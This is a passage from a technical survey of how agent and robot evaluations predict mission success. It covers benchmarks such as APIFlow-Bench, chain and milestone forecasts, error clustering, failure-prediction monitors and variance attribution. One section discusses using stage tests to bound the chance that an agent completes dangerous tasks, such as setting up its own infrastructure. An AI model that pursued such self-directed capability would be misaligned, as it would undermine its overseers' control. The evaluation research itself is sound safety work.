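The standard score can also fail to show the effect of a design change. Ide and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on one task, using demonstrations from a scripted controller. Its standard score stayed at 100%, but its success with moved objects fell from 93% to 35%. Extra training on human demonstrations caused a much smaller drop, averaging seven points over ten tasks.

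Small changes in wording greatly affected some policies. Adding two irrelevant words to the instruction, such as "instead presumably", cut one policy's success rate from 87% to 11%, while the rates of most others hardly changed. Real operators do not always use the wording found in benchmarks.

### From single tasks to missions

All these comparisons keep the task the same and change only the realism of the test. Most of the tasks are short. In the experiments with the video model, three of the four tasks had a time limit of about 20 seconds and the fourth about a minute, although the simulator can run stably for more than ten minutes. A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and physical cloth-folding supports using a simulator to compare policies for folding cloth, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do a longer job, such as a day's laundry.

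Sato and colleagues ran physical trials on two tasks, one requiring one placement and the other requiring two, which allows a small comparison across scale. For each task, they trained one policy on 100 human demonstrations and another on up to 1,000 demonstrations generated by their software. The table uses the product rule to forecast success with two placements from success with one.

| Policy and demonstrations | One placement | Forecast for two | Observed for two |
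|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, generated | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, human | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| SmolVLA, generated | 80% | 64% | 7% |
| SmolVLA, human | 73% | 54% | 27% |

The forecasts are good for $\pi_{0.5}$ but much too high for SmolVLA. The shorter task ranked the two policies correctly but greatly understated the difference between them. With human demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ led by 13 points on one placement and by 53 on two. For SmolVLA, generated demonstrations seemed slightly better than human ones on the shorter task but gave worse results on the longer one.

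Each rate comes from only 15 trials, so the last comparison amounts to one extra success on the short task and three fewer on the longer one. The objects also differed, and Sato and colleagues apparently trained a separate copy of each policy for each task. Fruit may be harder for SmolVLA to handle than a block. A proper test would use the same trained policy and the same objects, first in single placements and then in a sequence.

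Each step of a longer mission also starts with the objects where the previous step left them. In a hypothetical mission with five pick-ups, multiplying success rates of 98% per pick-up would give X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ each about a 90% chance of finishing. If every object were a few centimetres out of place, as in the tests by Ide and colleagues, the same calculation would give $\pi_{0.5}$ a 57% chance and X-VLA almost none.

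Ranawaka and colleagues found that scoring each step of a longer task separately raised the average correlation between simulated and physical results from 0.90 to 0.95. They point out that one difficult step may decide whether the whole task succeeds, so policies that differ on the other steps can have similar success rates. Scores for each step reveal those differences. This finding shows that simulated steps resemble physical steps, but not whether performance on the steps predicts success on the complete task.

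In the experiment closest to a mission, Lu and colleagues had a wheeled robot search for objects across several rooms. It succeeded in 12 of 20 simulated searches and 10 of 20 physical ones. Twenty trials of each kind are too few to rule out a large difference between the true success rates. The experiment also used only one policy and compared complete simulated searches with complete physical ones, so it can't show whether separate tests of recognising objects and finding a route would have predicted the result.

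## Experiments on steps and whole tasks in language-model agents

Language-model agents are easier to test at several levels than cars or robots because they work on computers. Researchers can give an agent a single step, then the whole task, and repeat both hundreds of times. In 2026 several teams compared the two levels, and their results seem to conflict. Agents completed some long tasks far more often than the product rule predicts, and others far less often.

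### Single subtasks and chains in APIFlow-Bench

One large comparison, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), comes from Postman, which makes software for working with APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data and actions from each other. It uses 13 generated worlds, each a simulated online service with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number.

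Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of 241 single subtasks and 226 chains. In a chain, the agent starts at the beginning of the storyline and must reach the goal of a later subtask. To pass, the agent must leave the service and its own workspace in the right state and give a final answer that is correct in every field.

The models passed 92.9% of runs on single subtasks and 74.4% on chains of 20. The 74.4% covers nine worlds and excludes two others in which no model ever passed the chain of 20. Including those two lowers the success rate to 60.9%. Their graders checked intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention, but a reference solution passes, so Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions or the models' abilities caused the failures.

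For the nine worlds, the product rule forecast a success rate of 41.4%, which is 33 points too low. The forecast used separate success rates for each model and world, so differences between models or between worlds do not explain the error. Using the overall average of 92.9% for every subtask would have given an even lower forecast, 23%. For chains of two, the forecast and the result were both about 84%, although large errors for individual worlds cancelled out. Going from two subtasks to 20 therefore lowered the success rate by about ten points, whereas the product rule predicted a drop of 43.

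### Why the chains did better than forecast

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the chains were easier to pass than their length suggests. A run only has to get the last subtask right, along with any earlier results it depends on, and such dependencies were rare by design. Successful runs on chains of 20 subtasks typically made 14 calls, so the agents evidently skipped some of the work.

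This could account for the whole gap, even if errors were independent. A forecast of 41.4% over 20 subtasks corresponds to a success rate of 95.7% on each. If only seven of the 20 had to succeed, the product rule would give 73%, almost exactly the observed result.

The second explanation is that failures are correlated. An agent that copes with the early part of a world tends to cope with the rest, so failures cluster in fewer runs and more runs have none. Wan and colleagues did not measure how much each explanation contributes. A tester could find out by grading every intermediate result in the same runs.

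Of the 219 failed runs on chains of 20 in the nine worlds, 169 (77%) had reached the correct state and failed only at final delivery. In these runs the agent reported a wrong value, left out a field or never submitted its answer in the required form. Whether that counts as mission failure depends on the mission. A missing field in the report may not matter if the job was to repair a customer's account, but the run was useless if the job was to supply a reading to another program.

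Two worlds account for 167 of those 169 runs. In these two worlds 11% of runs passed, while in the other seven about 92% did, close to the rate for single subtasks. In most worlds, then, the length of the chain barely lowered the pass rate. The average of 74% depends on the share of worlds that end with a difficult delivery, and nine worlds are too few to estimate that share well.

Success on single subtasks also only weakly predicted which model would do best on chains. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between the published success rates on single subtasks and on chains of 20 is 0.51. Nearly all of that correlation comes from four weak models. Among the other 15, which all passed more than 92% of their runs on single subtasks, it is 0.02. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on single subtasks but 12th on chains, while GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on single subtasks and first on chains. However,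 each model had only 55 runs on chains of 20, and the confidence intervals of all 19 models overlap, so much of the chain ranking may be noise.

Repeated runs showed clearer differences between the models. Across the whole benchmark, each model solved 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once in five runs, but the share solved in all five runs ranged from 42% to 86%. A tester who kept only the best of five results would miss most of the difference between models. That difference matters for an agent that changes real accounts, because it can't make five attempts and keep the best one.

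### Testing an agent stage by stage

Some tasks are so hard that agents almost never complete them, which leaves testers with no successes to count. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed the milestone method for such tasks. Testers divide the task into ordered stages and run the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each stage. They multiply the stages' success rates to estimate the success rate on the whole task. If an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, the estimate is one success in 10,000 attempts. Measuring such a low rate directly would take too many runs to be practical, but 50 runs of each stage would give a rough estimate.

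The method comes closer than isolated tests do to the general formula for a mission that needs every step, because each stage starts from a state that earlier successes could have left. However, Højmark and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that it underestimated the true success rate on many tasks. The method assumes a fixed route through the milestones, so an agent that would have found another way to the goal gets no credit for it in the stage tests.

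In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what testers can conclude from a "clean sheet", their term for a record in which an agent fails every stage test. Such a record can only support a claim that the agent is unlikely to complete the whole task. Developers want this evidence for dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure.

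Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has failed all ten tests of each. If its success rate were $p$ at every stage, the chance of 40 failures would be $(1-p)^{40}$, which drops below 2.5% once $p$ exceeds 8.8%. At a rate of 8.8%, the chance of passing all four stages is $0.088^4$, or 0.006%. Unequal rates that make 40 failures equally likely give a smaller chance of passing all four.

An agent in the real world may try many times, so its chance of eventually completing the task depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count every try at a stage as one attempt and ask how many attempts an agent can make while its chance of completion stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the clean test record supports that limit for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every stage it has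 passed, the same record supports it for only ten. To forecast completion, the tester therefore needs to know whether the working environment saves the agent's progress, as well as the results of the stage tests.

The calculation holds only if the agent never does better at a stage in the real task than in the stage tests, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. The tests cannot show whether this is true. Suppose one user in ten helps the agent so well that it passes every stage, and it fails every stage with the other nine. Each stage then has a 10% success rate when tested with a random user. Multiplying the rates for two stages gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10% because the same user is present for both.

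### Whether steps keep their difficulty in a longer task

The product rule and the milestone method both assume that a step is about as hard in the full task as when tested alone. Zhao (2026) checked this assumption with an arithmetic task in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. A 24-step task is the same as the first half of a 48-step task, and a program can check every step.

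Zhao ran four preregistered experiments, fixing the analysis plan before collecting the data. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each task length. The table shows how much less often the models got all the shared first steps right when the task was twice as long.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
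| Replication, first sampling setting | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, second sampling setting | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Search for causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 (72%) did when the task continued to step 48. Squaring the 87% gives a product-rule forecast that 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right, but the published figures imply that at most 22% did.

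Most of the added difficulty came from the longer input. In the third experiment, Zhao gave the model the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) to the prompt. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and the longer request also seemed to matter. To predict how a step will go in a mission, a tester should therefore use the mission's full input, including the parts the step doesn't need.

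Most of the errors on the shared steps came near the end of the shorter task, so a test of only the first few steps would have missed the problem. In the replication with the second sampling setting, among runs that had been correct up to step 18, Qwen3-8B failed in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it went on to step 48.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its error rate fell back to about the level of a 24-step task. This is a small version of the milestone method, and its forecast would have been far too optimistic. Multiplying the success rates of the two halves would predict success in roughly 70% of runs or more, but fewer than 40% of the complete runs in that experiment got all 48 steps right. The method's bias can therefore go in the opposite direction from the one Højmark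 and colleagues found. Operators who can verify an intermediate result may be able to reduce errors by starting a new task from it.

Both models are small, and neither was tested as an agent with tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for stronger models on realistic tasks. Even so, the experiments show that a model can do well on a short task and less well on the same steps in a longer one.

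### What success curves show about risk within a task

A related dispute concerns the time horizon, a widely used measure of agents' abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots an agent's success rate against the time people need for each task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Toby Ord observed in 2025 that these data were fitted well by a constant hazard, which means that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

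Later analyses found that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant hazard rate would predict. Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard, or the risk of failure at each moment, probably declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a mission would be less likely to fail in the second, and testers could concentrate on the early part of missions.

Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because each point on it comes from different tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with 95% probability and each hour of a hard task with 40% probability. It completes 67.5% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 32.5% in the first hour to 21% in the second, even though it is constant within every task.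 This happens because most runs on hard tasks fail in the first hour, so the runs that reach the second hour are mainly on easy tasks.

The formula METR fits to its data is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time people need, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Zhao proves that if $\beta$ is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce exactly this curve. So can tasks in which the hazard rises. A curve with a $\beta$ of 0.8, for example, is equally compatible with falling, constant and rising hazards. More data of the same kind would not help, because all three possibilities predict the same curve.

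Running each task twice can show whether the hazard changes within a task. If it is constant, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard rises within tasks, and if they succeed less often, it falls.

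However, this comparison assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and that assumption failed in the arithmetic experiments. When Zhao applied a version of the method to METR's data, he found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, he found evidence of a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, that evidence disappeared when the analysis used only tasks with a measured human completion time. Even where the hazard appeared to rise, the reason could be that longer tasks are harder from the start.

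The dispute therefore remains open. A time horizon can still summarise how often an agent completes tasks of a given length, but it does not show when the agent is most likely to fail during a mission.

### How one error leads to the next

The risk at each step also depends on whether the agent has already gone wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents from several companies. In the software engineering and computer use runs, every step had a label. A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to something that was mistaken given the evidence it had and that led away from a solution.

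| Previous step | Next step wrong, software engineering | Next step wrong, computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 58.1% |

If these rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps in software engineering would be wrong. A tester who knew only this average would forecast that 37% of runs would complete 20 steps without an error. Accounting for the clustering of errors raises the forecast to 53%. For computer use, 11% of steps would be wrong, and the forecast would be 9% from the average alone and 32% with clustering. These differences are the effect of persistent errors described earlier, calculated here from measured rates.

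Some of the clustering arises because the rates combine many tasks and agents make more errors on hard ones. A wrong step is therefore partly a sign that the task is hard, and isolating the causal effect of one error on another requires an experiment.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment with a simple adding task. On each turn, the model had to look up a word's value in a list and add it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models were just as vulnerable. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect may be weak in current agents, most of which reason this way.

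The adding task also shows how little a single-step test can reveal. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step when they answered without reasoning. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. If accuracy were constant, that would require an error rate of about 4.5% per step.

Whether an agent recovers from an error depends heavily on the environment. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of cases, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task in only 19% of cases.

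These recovery rates can change a forecast more than the error rates do. Combining them with the figures for 20 steps gives about 87% mission success for software engineering (53% without an error, plus recovery in 72% of the rest) and 45% for computer use. Both are probably too high, because the calculation counts every run without a clear mistake as a success, and about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake. But the comparison shows why a step's error rate in one working environment cannot be applied to another.

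### Reconciling the results

The table brings the forecasts together. The last two rows come from the calculation for 20 steps without an error, before any recovery.

| Long task | Where the step success rate came from | Product rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 20 API subtasks | Each subtask tested alone | 41% | 74% |
| 48 arithmetic steps | The first 24 steps tested alone | 76% | At most 22% |
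| 20 software steps | All steps in complete runs | 37% | 53% |
| 20 computer-use steps | All steps in complete runs | 9% | 32% |

The arithmetic forecast was too high because it used success rates from short tasks, and the steps became harder in the long task. The forecasts for software and computer use were too low because their averages included steps that came after an error. The general formula excludes those steps, since a mission that needs every step has already failed by then. Both problems can affect the same agent, which may make its first error sooner than forecast from short tests and then make many more, lowering the average over the whole run.

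Unlike in the other cases, a chain in APIFlow-Bench could pass even if the model did not complete every subtask. The model gpt-oss-20b was tested on both this benchmark and the arithmetic task, which helps to separate the effect of the task from that of the model. It passed 88% of its runs on single API subtasks. Raising that rate to the 20th power gives a forecast of 8% for chains of 20, but the model passed 69% of its runs on such chains in the nine worlds. On the arithmetic task, doubling the length lowered its score by 31.5 points on steps it could already do. The direction of the forecast's error therefore depends on the task and its grading, even for the same model.

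A better forecast would use each step's success rate within full-length tasks, counting only runs that were correct up to that step. But measuring those rates means running the full task many times, so testing steps saves much less work. An alternative that needs fewer full runs is to test steps with the full input and from states that real runs produced, then check the forecast against a small number of complete runs.

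### Warnings during a run

An early-warning indicator could also be used during a mission, so that an operator can stop the agent or take over. Agents seldom report that they are in trouble. In APIFlow-Bench, only seven of the 219 failed runs on chains of 20 included a request for clarification or a report that the agent was stuck. Researchers have therefore built separate monitors that use the first part of a run to predict whether it will fail.

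Published monitors often achieve an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half.

These results may show little about the run in progress, according to Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A monitor that uses no information from the run, and assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and 90% to those at the second, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail, so its AUROC within each task is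 0.5.

On real benchmarks, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual score are between different tasks or different models. In a collection of 80,036 programming runs, a predictor that used only each model's past failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall. A monitor that read the runs scored much worse overall and was only slightly better than chance at comparing attempts by the same model at the same task.

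| Turns observed | AUROC over all tasks | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same weakness in monitors that other teams had built, and in programs that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. Early in a run, these scored between about 0.45 and 0.57 within a task. The signal in the table grows as the run proceeds, but the runs in the table came from older Llama 3 models. In a second collection, from the stronger Qwen3-Coder, the monitor stayed at chance through all 20 turns. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that this kind of warning could become less accurate as agents improve.

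Some published scores also use information that an operator would not have. One monitor scored 0.63 after the first quarter of each run, but an operator can't tell when a quarter has passed until the run ends. After a fixed number of turns that covered a similar share of the run, it scored 0.57.

The researchers replayed recorded runs under a limited token budget and simulated monitors of different quality to find out how good a monitor would have to be. Stopping doubtful runs at the fifth turn increased the number of solved tasks only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. These thresholds apply to stopping runs to save computing. An operator who fears irreversible damage might act on a less reliable alarm, because a needless stop does little harm compared with the damage.

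Knowing which tasks were hard was much more useful for reducing computation. With a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that chose tasks partly by another model's success on them solved 162 of 500 tasks, compared with 53 when the tasks were attempted in order. The policy also relied on the average number of tokens each task used, which a developer would have to estimate for new tasks. Low-level evidence of difficulty can therefore help a manager decide which missions to give an agent, even when it can't show which attempt is going wrong.

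The errors that cause agents to fail often occur early in a run, so late errors do not explain why early warnings are weak. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of failure in 95 failed runs. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. A monitor that checked an agent's beliefs against its observations might therefore give useful warnings. However, the study included no successful runs, so it cannot show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

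Finding errors in a complete record is also difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in failed runs, and the best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. They then trained a small model called Scout on labelled steps and used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer-use tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks. Since the attempts were at the same task, Scout must have detected more than the task's difficulty. Scout judges attempts only after they finish, so it can't stop a bad run, but it can reject the result before anyone relies on it.

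## Attributing differences in outcome to levels of the system

Lanus and colleagues asked whether task-level results predict mission success and how much of the variance in success and failure their framework captures. Knowing where this variance arises helps engineers decide where to spend money on improvements. It may arise in the components, in the agents or machines that contain them, in the assembly, including its operators, or in the environment. It may also be due to chance, when the same configuration repeats the same mission and gets a different result.

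### Splitting the variance

Count success as 1 and failure as 0. For any factor $A$ that testers record, such as the version of a classifier, the law of total variance splits the variance of the outcome $Y$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A]) + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid A)]$$

The variance in mission outcomes has two parts. The first is the variance between the success rates of the different versions. The second is the average variance among missions that use the same version.

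Testers can split the remaining variance by another factor, and continue level by level. Let $C$ stand for the components, $G$ for the agent, $S$ for the assembly and $W$ for the working environment:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Var}(Y) = {} & \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]) \\
& + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C, G] \mid C)] \\
& + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C, G, S] \mid C, G)] \\
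& + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C, G, S, W] \mid C, G, S)] \\
& + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid C, G, S, W)]
\end{aligned}$$

Each middle line is the variance that one more level adds among missions that are alike at all earlier levels. The last line is the run-to-run variance plus the effect of anything nobody recorded.

Suppose a satellite network runs a quarter of its missions with each combination of algorithm (old or new) and crew (untrained or trained).

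| | Untrained crew | Trained crew |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 60% | 60% |
| New algorithm | 60% | 90% |

The overall success rate is 67.5%, and the variance between the four configurations' rates is 0.0169. Missions with the new algorithm succeed 75% of the time and those with the old one 60%, so each algorithm's rate is 7.5 percentage points from the overall rate. Squaring 0.075 gives 0.0056, a third of the variance. The crews' success rates differ by the same amount, which accounts for another third.

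The last third is the interaction. If the two advantages added up, the new algorithm with a trained crew would succeed 82.5% of the time, but it succeeds 90%. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compared ten language models in seven kinds of agent software, calculates interactions the same way, by subtracting the averages for the model and the software from each result and adding back the overall average.

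These thirds describe the differences between configurations, but single missions vary much more. The variance of a single mission's outcome is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 0.24 for a success rate of 60% and 0.09 for 90%, and it averages 0.2025 over the four configurations. Adding the variance of 0.0169 between configurations gives a total of 0.2194, so the configuration explains only about 8% of the variance in single-mission outcomes.

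### Why a small share can go with a good forecast

The best combination of algorithm and crew succeeds 30 percentage points more often than the others, even though the choice of combination accounts for only 8% of the variation in outcomes. The share is low because a mission can only succeed or fail, so even an exact success rate leaves the outcome of one mission uncertain. A tester who knew all four success rates could still make perfectly calibrated forecasts and would know which combination to send.

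Chance mostly averages out over many missions. If each configuration flies 100 missions, the variance due to chance in its measured success rate falls from 0.2025 to about 0.002. The configuration then explains 89% of the variance in measured success rates. Evaluators should therefore say whether the share of variance they report for a test framework applies to single missions or to averages.

Low shares have been measured for coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models attempted 642 programming tasks in each of three kinds of agent software. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the software 0.3%. A share of 2.7% can still matter a lot to a buyer, because it would correspond to a gap of 20 percentage points between the best and worst of three models whose success rates were evenly spaced around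 50%.

Each factor's share of the variance also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose the network's owners train more staff, so that trained crews handle 90% of missions. The four success rates stay the same, but the algorithm's share of the variance between configurations rises from 33% to 82%, and the shares of the crew and the interaction drop to 9% each. If every crew were trained, the crew's share would be zero. A statement such as "the algorithm explains a third of the variance" is therefore true only of a particular set of missions. A tester can also change the figure by adding a very bad algorithm to the comparison.

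The mix of tasks also affects an agent's overall success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) applies the law of total variance to tasks and repeated runs. In its example, an agent has a 20% chance of success on a task that makes up three quarters of its work and an 80% chance on another that makes up the rest, so its overall success rate is 35%.

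Suppose a larger population of tasks has the same mixture of difficulties, and a tester can make 1,000 runs. If the tester draws ten tasks at random and runs each one 100 times, the measured success rate will have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the tester instead runs 1,000 different tasks once each, the standard deviation will be about 1.5 points. Repetition reduces the chance variation within each task, but the ten tasks may still be unusually easy or hard. Similarly, a naval exercise that repeats one scenario in one week's weather may test unusually easy or hard conditions.

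### Shares measured in AI agents

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. They gave a coding agent scientific tasks for which a published specialist model existed, and the agent had to find that model and work out how to use it. The tasks were estimating the distances of galaxies through their redshift, answering astronomy questions, recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence, and predicting how RNA folds.

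The study varied the information the agent received, how it reasoned, how firmly it was told to check its work, how much time it had, and the size of its language model. Each of the 432 resulting configurations ran five times on each task. In 42% of the pairs of configuration and task, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. This figure ranged from 18% on the astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding.

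To measure how far a single run can be trusted, they used the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single results that comes from differences between configurations. It was 39% over all completed runs on the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model, and 46% after they excluded runs with trivially bad results. Averaging several runs raises it. If the intraclass correlation for one run is $r$, then for the average of $n$ runs it is

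$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

When a single run has an $r$ of 0.46, averaging five runs raises it to 0.81. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore conclude that about five runs are enough to compare configurations reliably. This holds only on average. For the galaxies, the 95% confidence interval for a typical configuration's five-run average was ±92% of the gap between a trivial score and the specialist's score.

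Information had the largest effect on all three tasks. On the DNA task, the average score differed by 1.9 run-to-run standard deviations between the best and worst levels of information, and by 0.7 between the best and worst models. But the information ranged from nothing to a complete recipe, while the three models belonged to one family, so different ranges could have produced a different order. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect.

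Interactions could also reverse an effect. More time raised the scores of agents with the largest model but lowered the average scores of agents with the smaller models. The agents with smaller models finished more often, and their scores may have dropped because the extra time let them complete and submit bad solutions. A tester who varied only the time limit, using a small model, would have wrongly concluded that more time lowers the largest model's scores too.

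The astronomy questions show that a component's score can fail to predict how well the whole system does. The language model alone answered 97% of them correctly, but the agents averaged 69%. In nearly every run, the agent handed the questions to a specialist model, which got only 67% right, instead of answering them with its own language model.

Several studies have compared how much the model and the software around it, which researchers call a harness, scaffold or framework, contribute to differences in outcome, and their estimates vary widely. *MedicalHarness* (2026) covers medical tasks, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) covers coding agents, and *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) covers teams of agents.

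| Study | Model | Software | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedicalHarness* | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% run-to-run |
| *Model or Scaffold?*, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% | none |
| *Model or Scaffold?*, well-connected runs | 81% | 14% | 5% | none |
| Emde and colleagues | 41% | 26% | 32%, with chance | none |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 2.7% | 0.3% | not separate | 32% task, 65% other |

The last row differs so much mainly because it covers single attempts, while the others cover average scores or estimated abilities. The two rows for *Model or Scaffold?* come from the same data. Most of the 166 runs involved a model or a scaffold that appeared only once, so the data could not separate their effects, and the statistical method's starting assumptions largely determined the split. The 81% comes from the runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold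 with at least two models. Records of fielded systems often have the same weakness, because each contractor's algorithm usually runs on that contractor's hardware.

Emde and colleagues conclude that, among models of similar ability, the choice of framework matters about as much as the choice of model. They tested three of each. On average, scores within one framework ranged over 14.2 points between models, and scores for one model ranged over 12.4 points between frameworks. Both averages include the interaction between model and framework. When this is separated out using the figures in their results table, the model clearly matters more, accounting for 41% of the variation in scores against 26% for the framework, averaged over six kinds of task. Emde and colleagues expect the model's effect to be larger when cheap models are compared with expensive ones.

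The framework's effect on performance varies substantially between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90% on travel tasks in the smolagents framework and 60% in LlamaIndex. GPT-5-mini did worst in smolagents, which requires a tool call at every step. The model kept asking the simulated user for clarification, misread the message that no more questions were allowed, and repeated the request up to 23 times. Other models did not do this in smolagents, and GPT-5-mini did not do it in the other frameworks, so testing the model or the framework separately would have missed the problem.

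Training can make a model dependent on its harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. It also cites an analysis in which the choice of agent explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the interaction between agent and task explained 7% to 23%, so which agent did better depended mostly on the task.

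In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) kept the model fixed in most of their tests and varied how the agents worked together. In large groups, coordination success fell from above 90% to below 30% when the pattern of connections between agents did not suit the task. Making agents write their plans in a fixed format lowered accuracy by up to 32 points, because the agents got the format wrong. These effects are large, but an experiment that keeps the model fixed cannot show that architecture matters more than the model.

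Other comparisons found that the software around the model hardly affected success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. If a mission has a strict limit on time or computing power, that difference in tokens could decide whether it succeeds, even though the success rates in the test are similar.

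### Differences too small to attribute

Before attributing a difference in outcome to any level of the system, a tester has to know how large a difference chance alone can produce. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured this incidentally while comparing ways for agents handling simulated customer-service requests to share records of failed attempts. On the first attempt at each task there were no failures to share, so every version of the system worked in essentially the same way.

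One version nevertheless beat another by 18 points over 100 tasks, a gap that a standard statistical test rated as very unlikely to be due to chance. In a repeat of the experiment, the same version was 3 points behind. Combining both experiments gave an upper limit of about 15 points for such gaps.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten published designs for coordinating agents. Seven had reported gains smaller than the differences between these equivalent versions, and an eighth was within the same range. The seven designs may still work, because the researchers measured chance variation for one small model on one set of tasks, and their checks showed that its size differed for other models and tasks. Each design would need repeated runs in its original setting to show whether its gain exceeds chance variation. The researchers also recommend scoring only attempts in which the agents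 have something to share, because the remaining attempts add noise.

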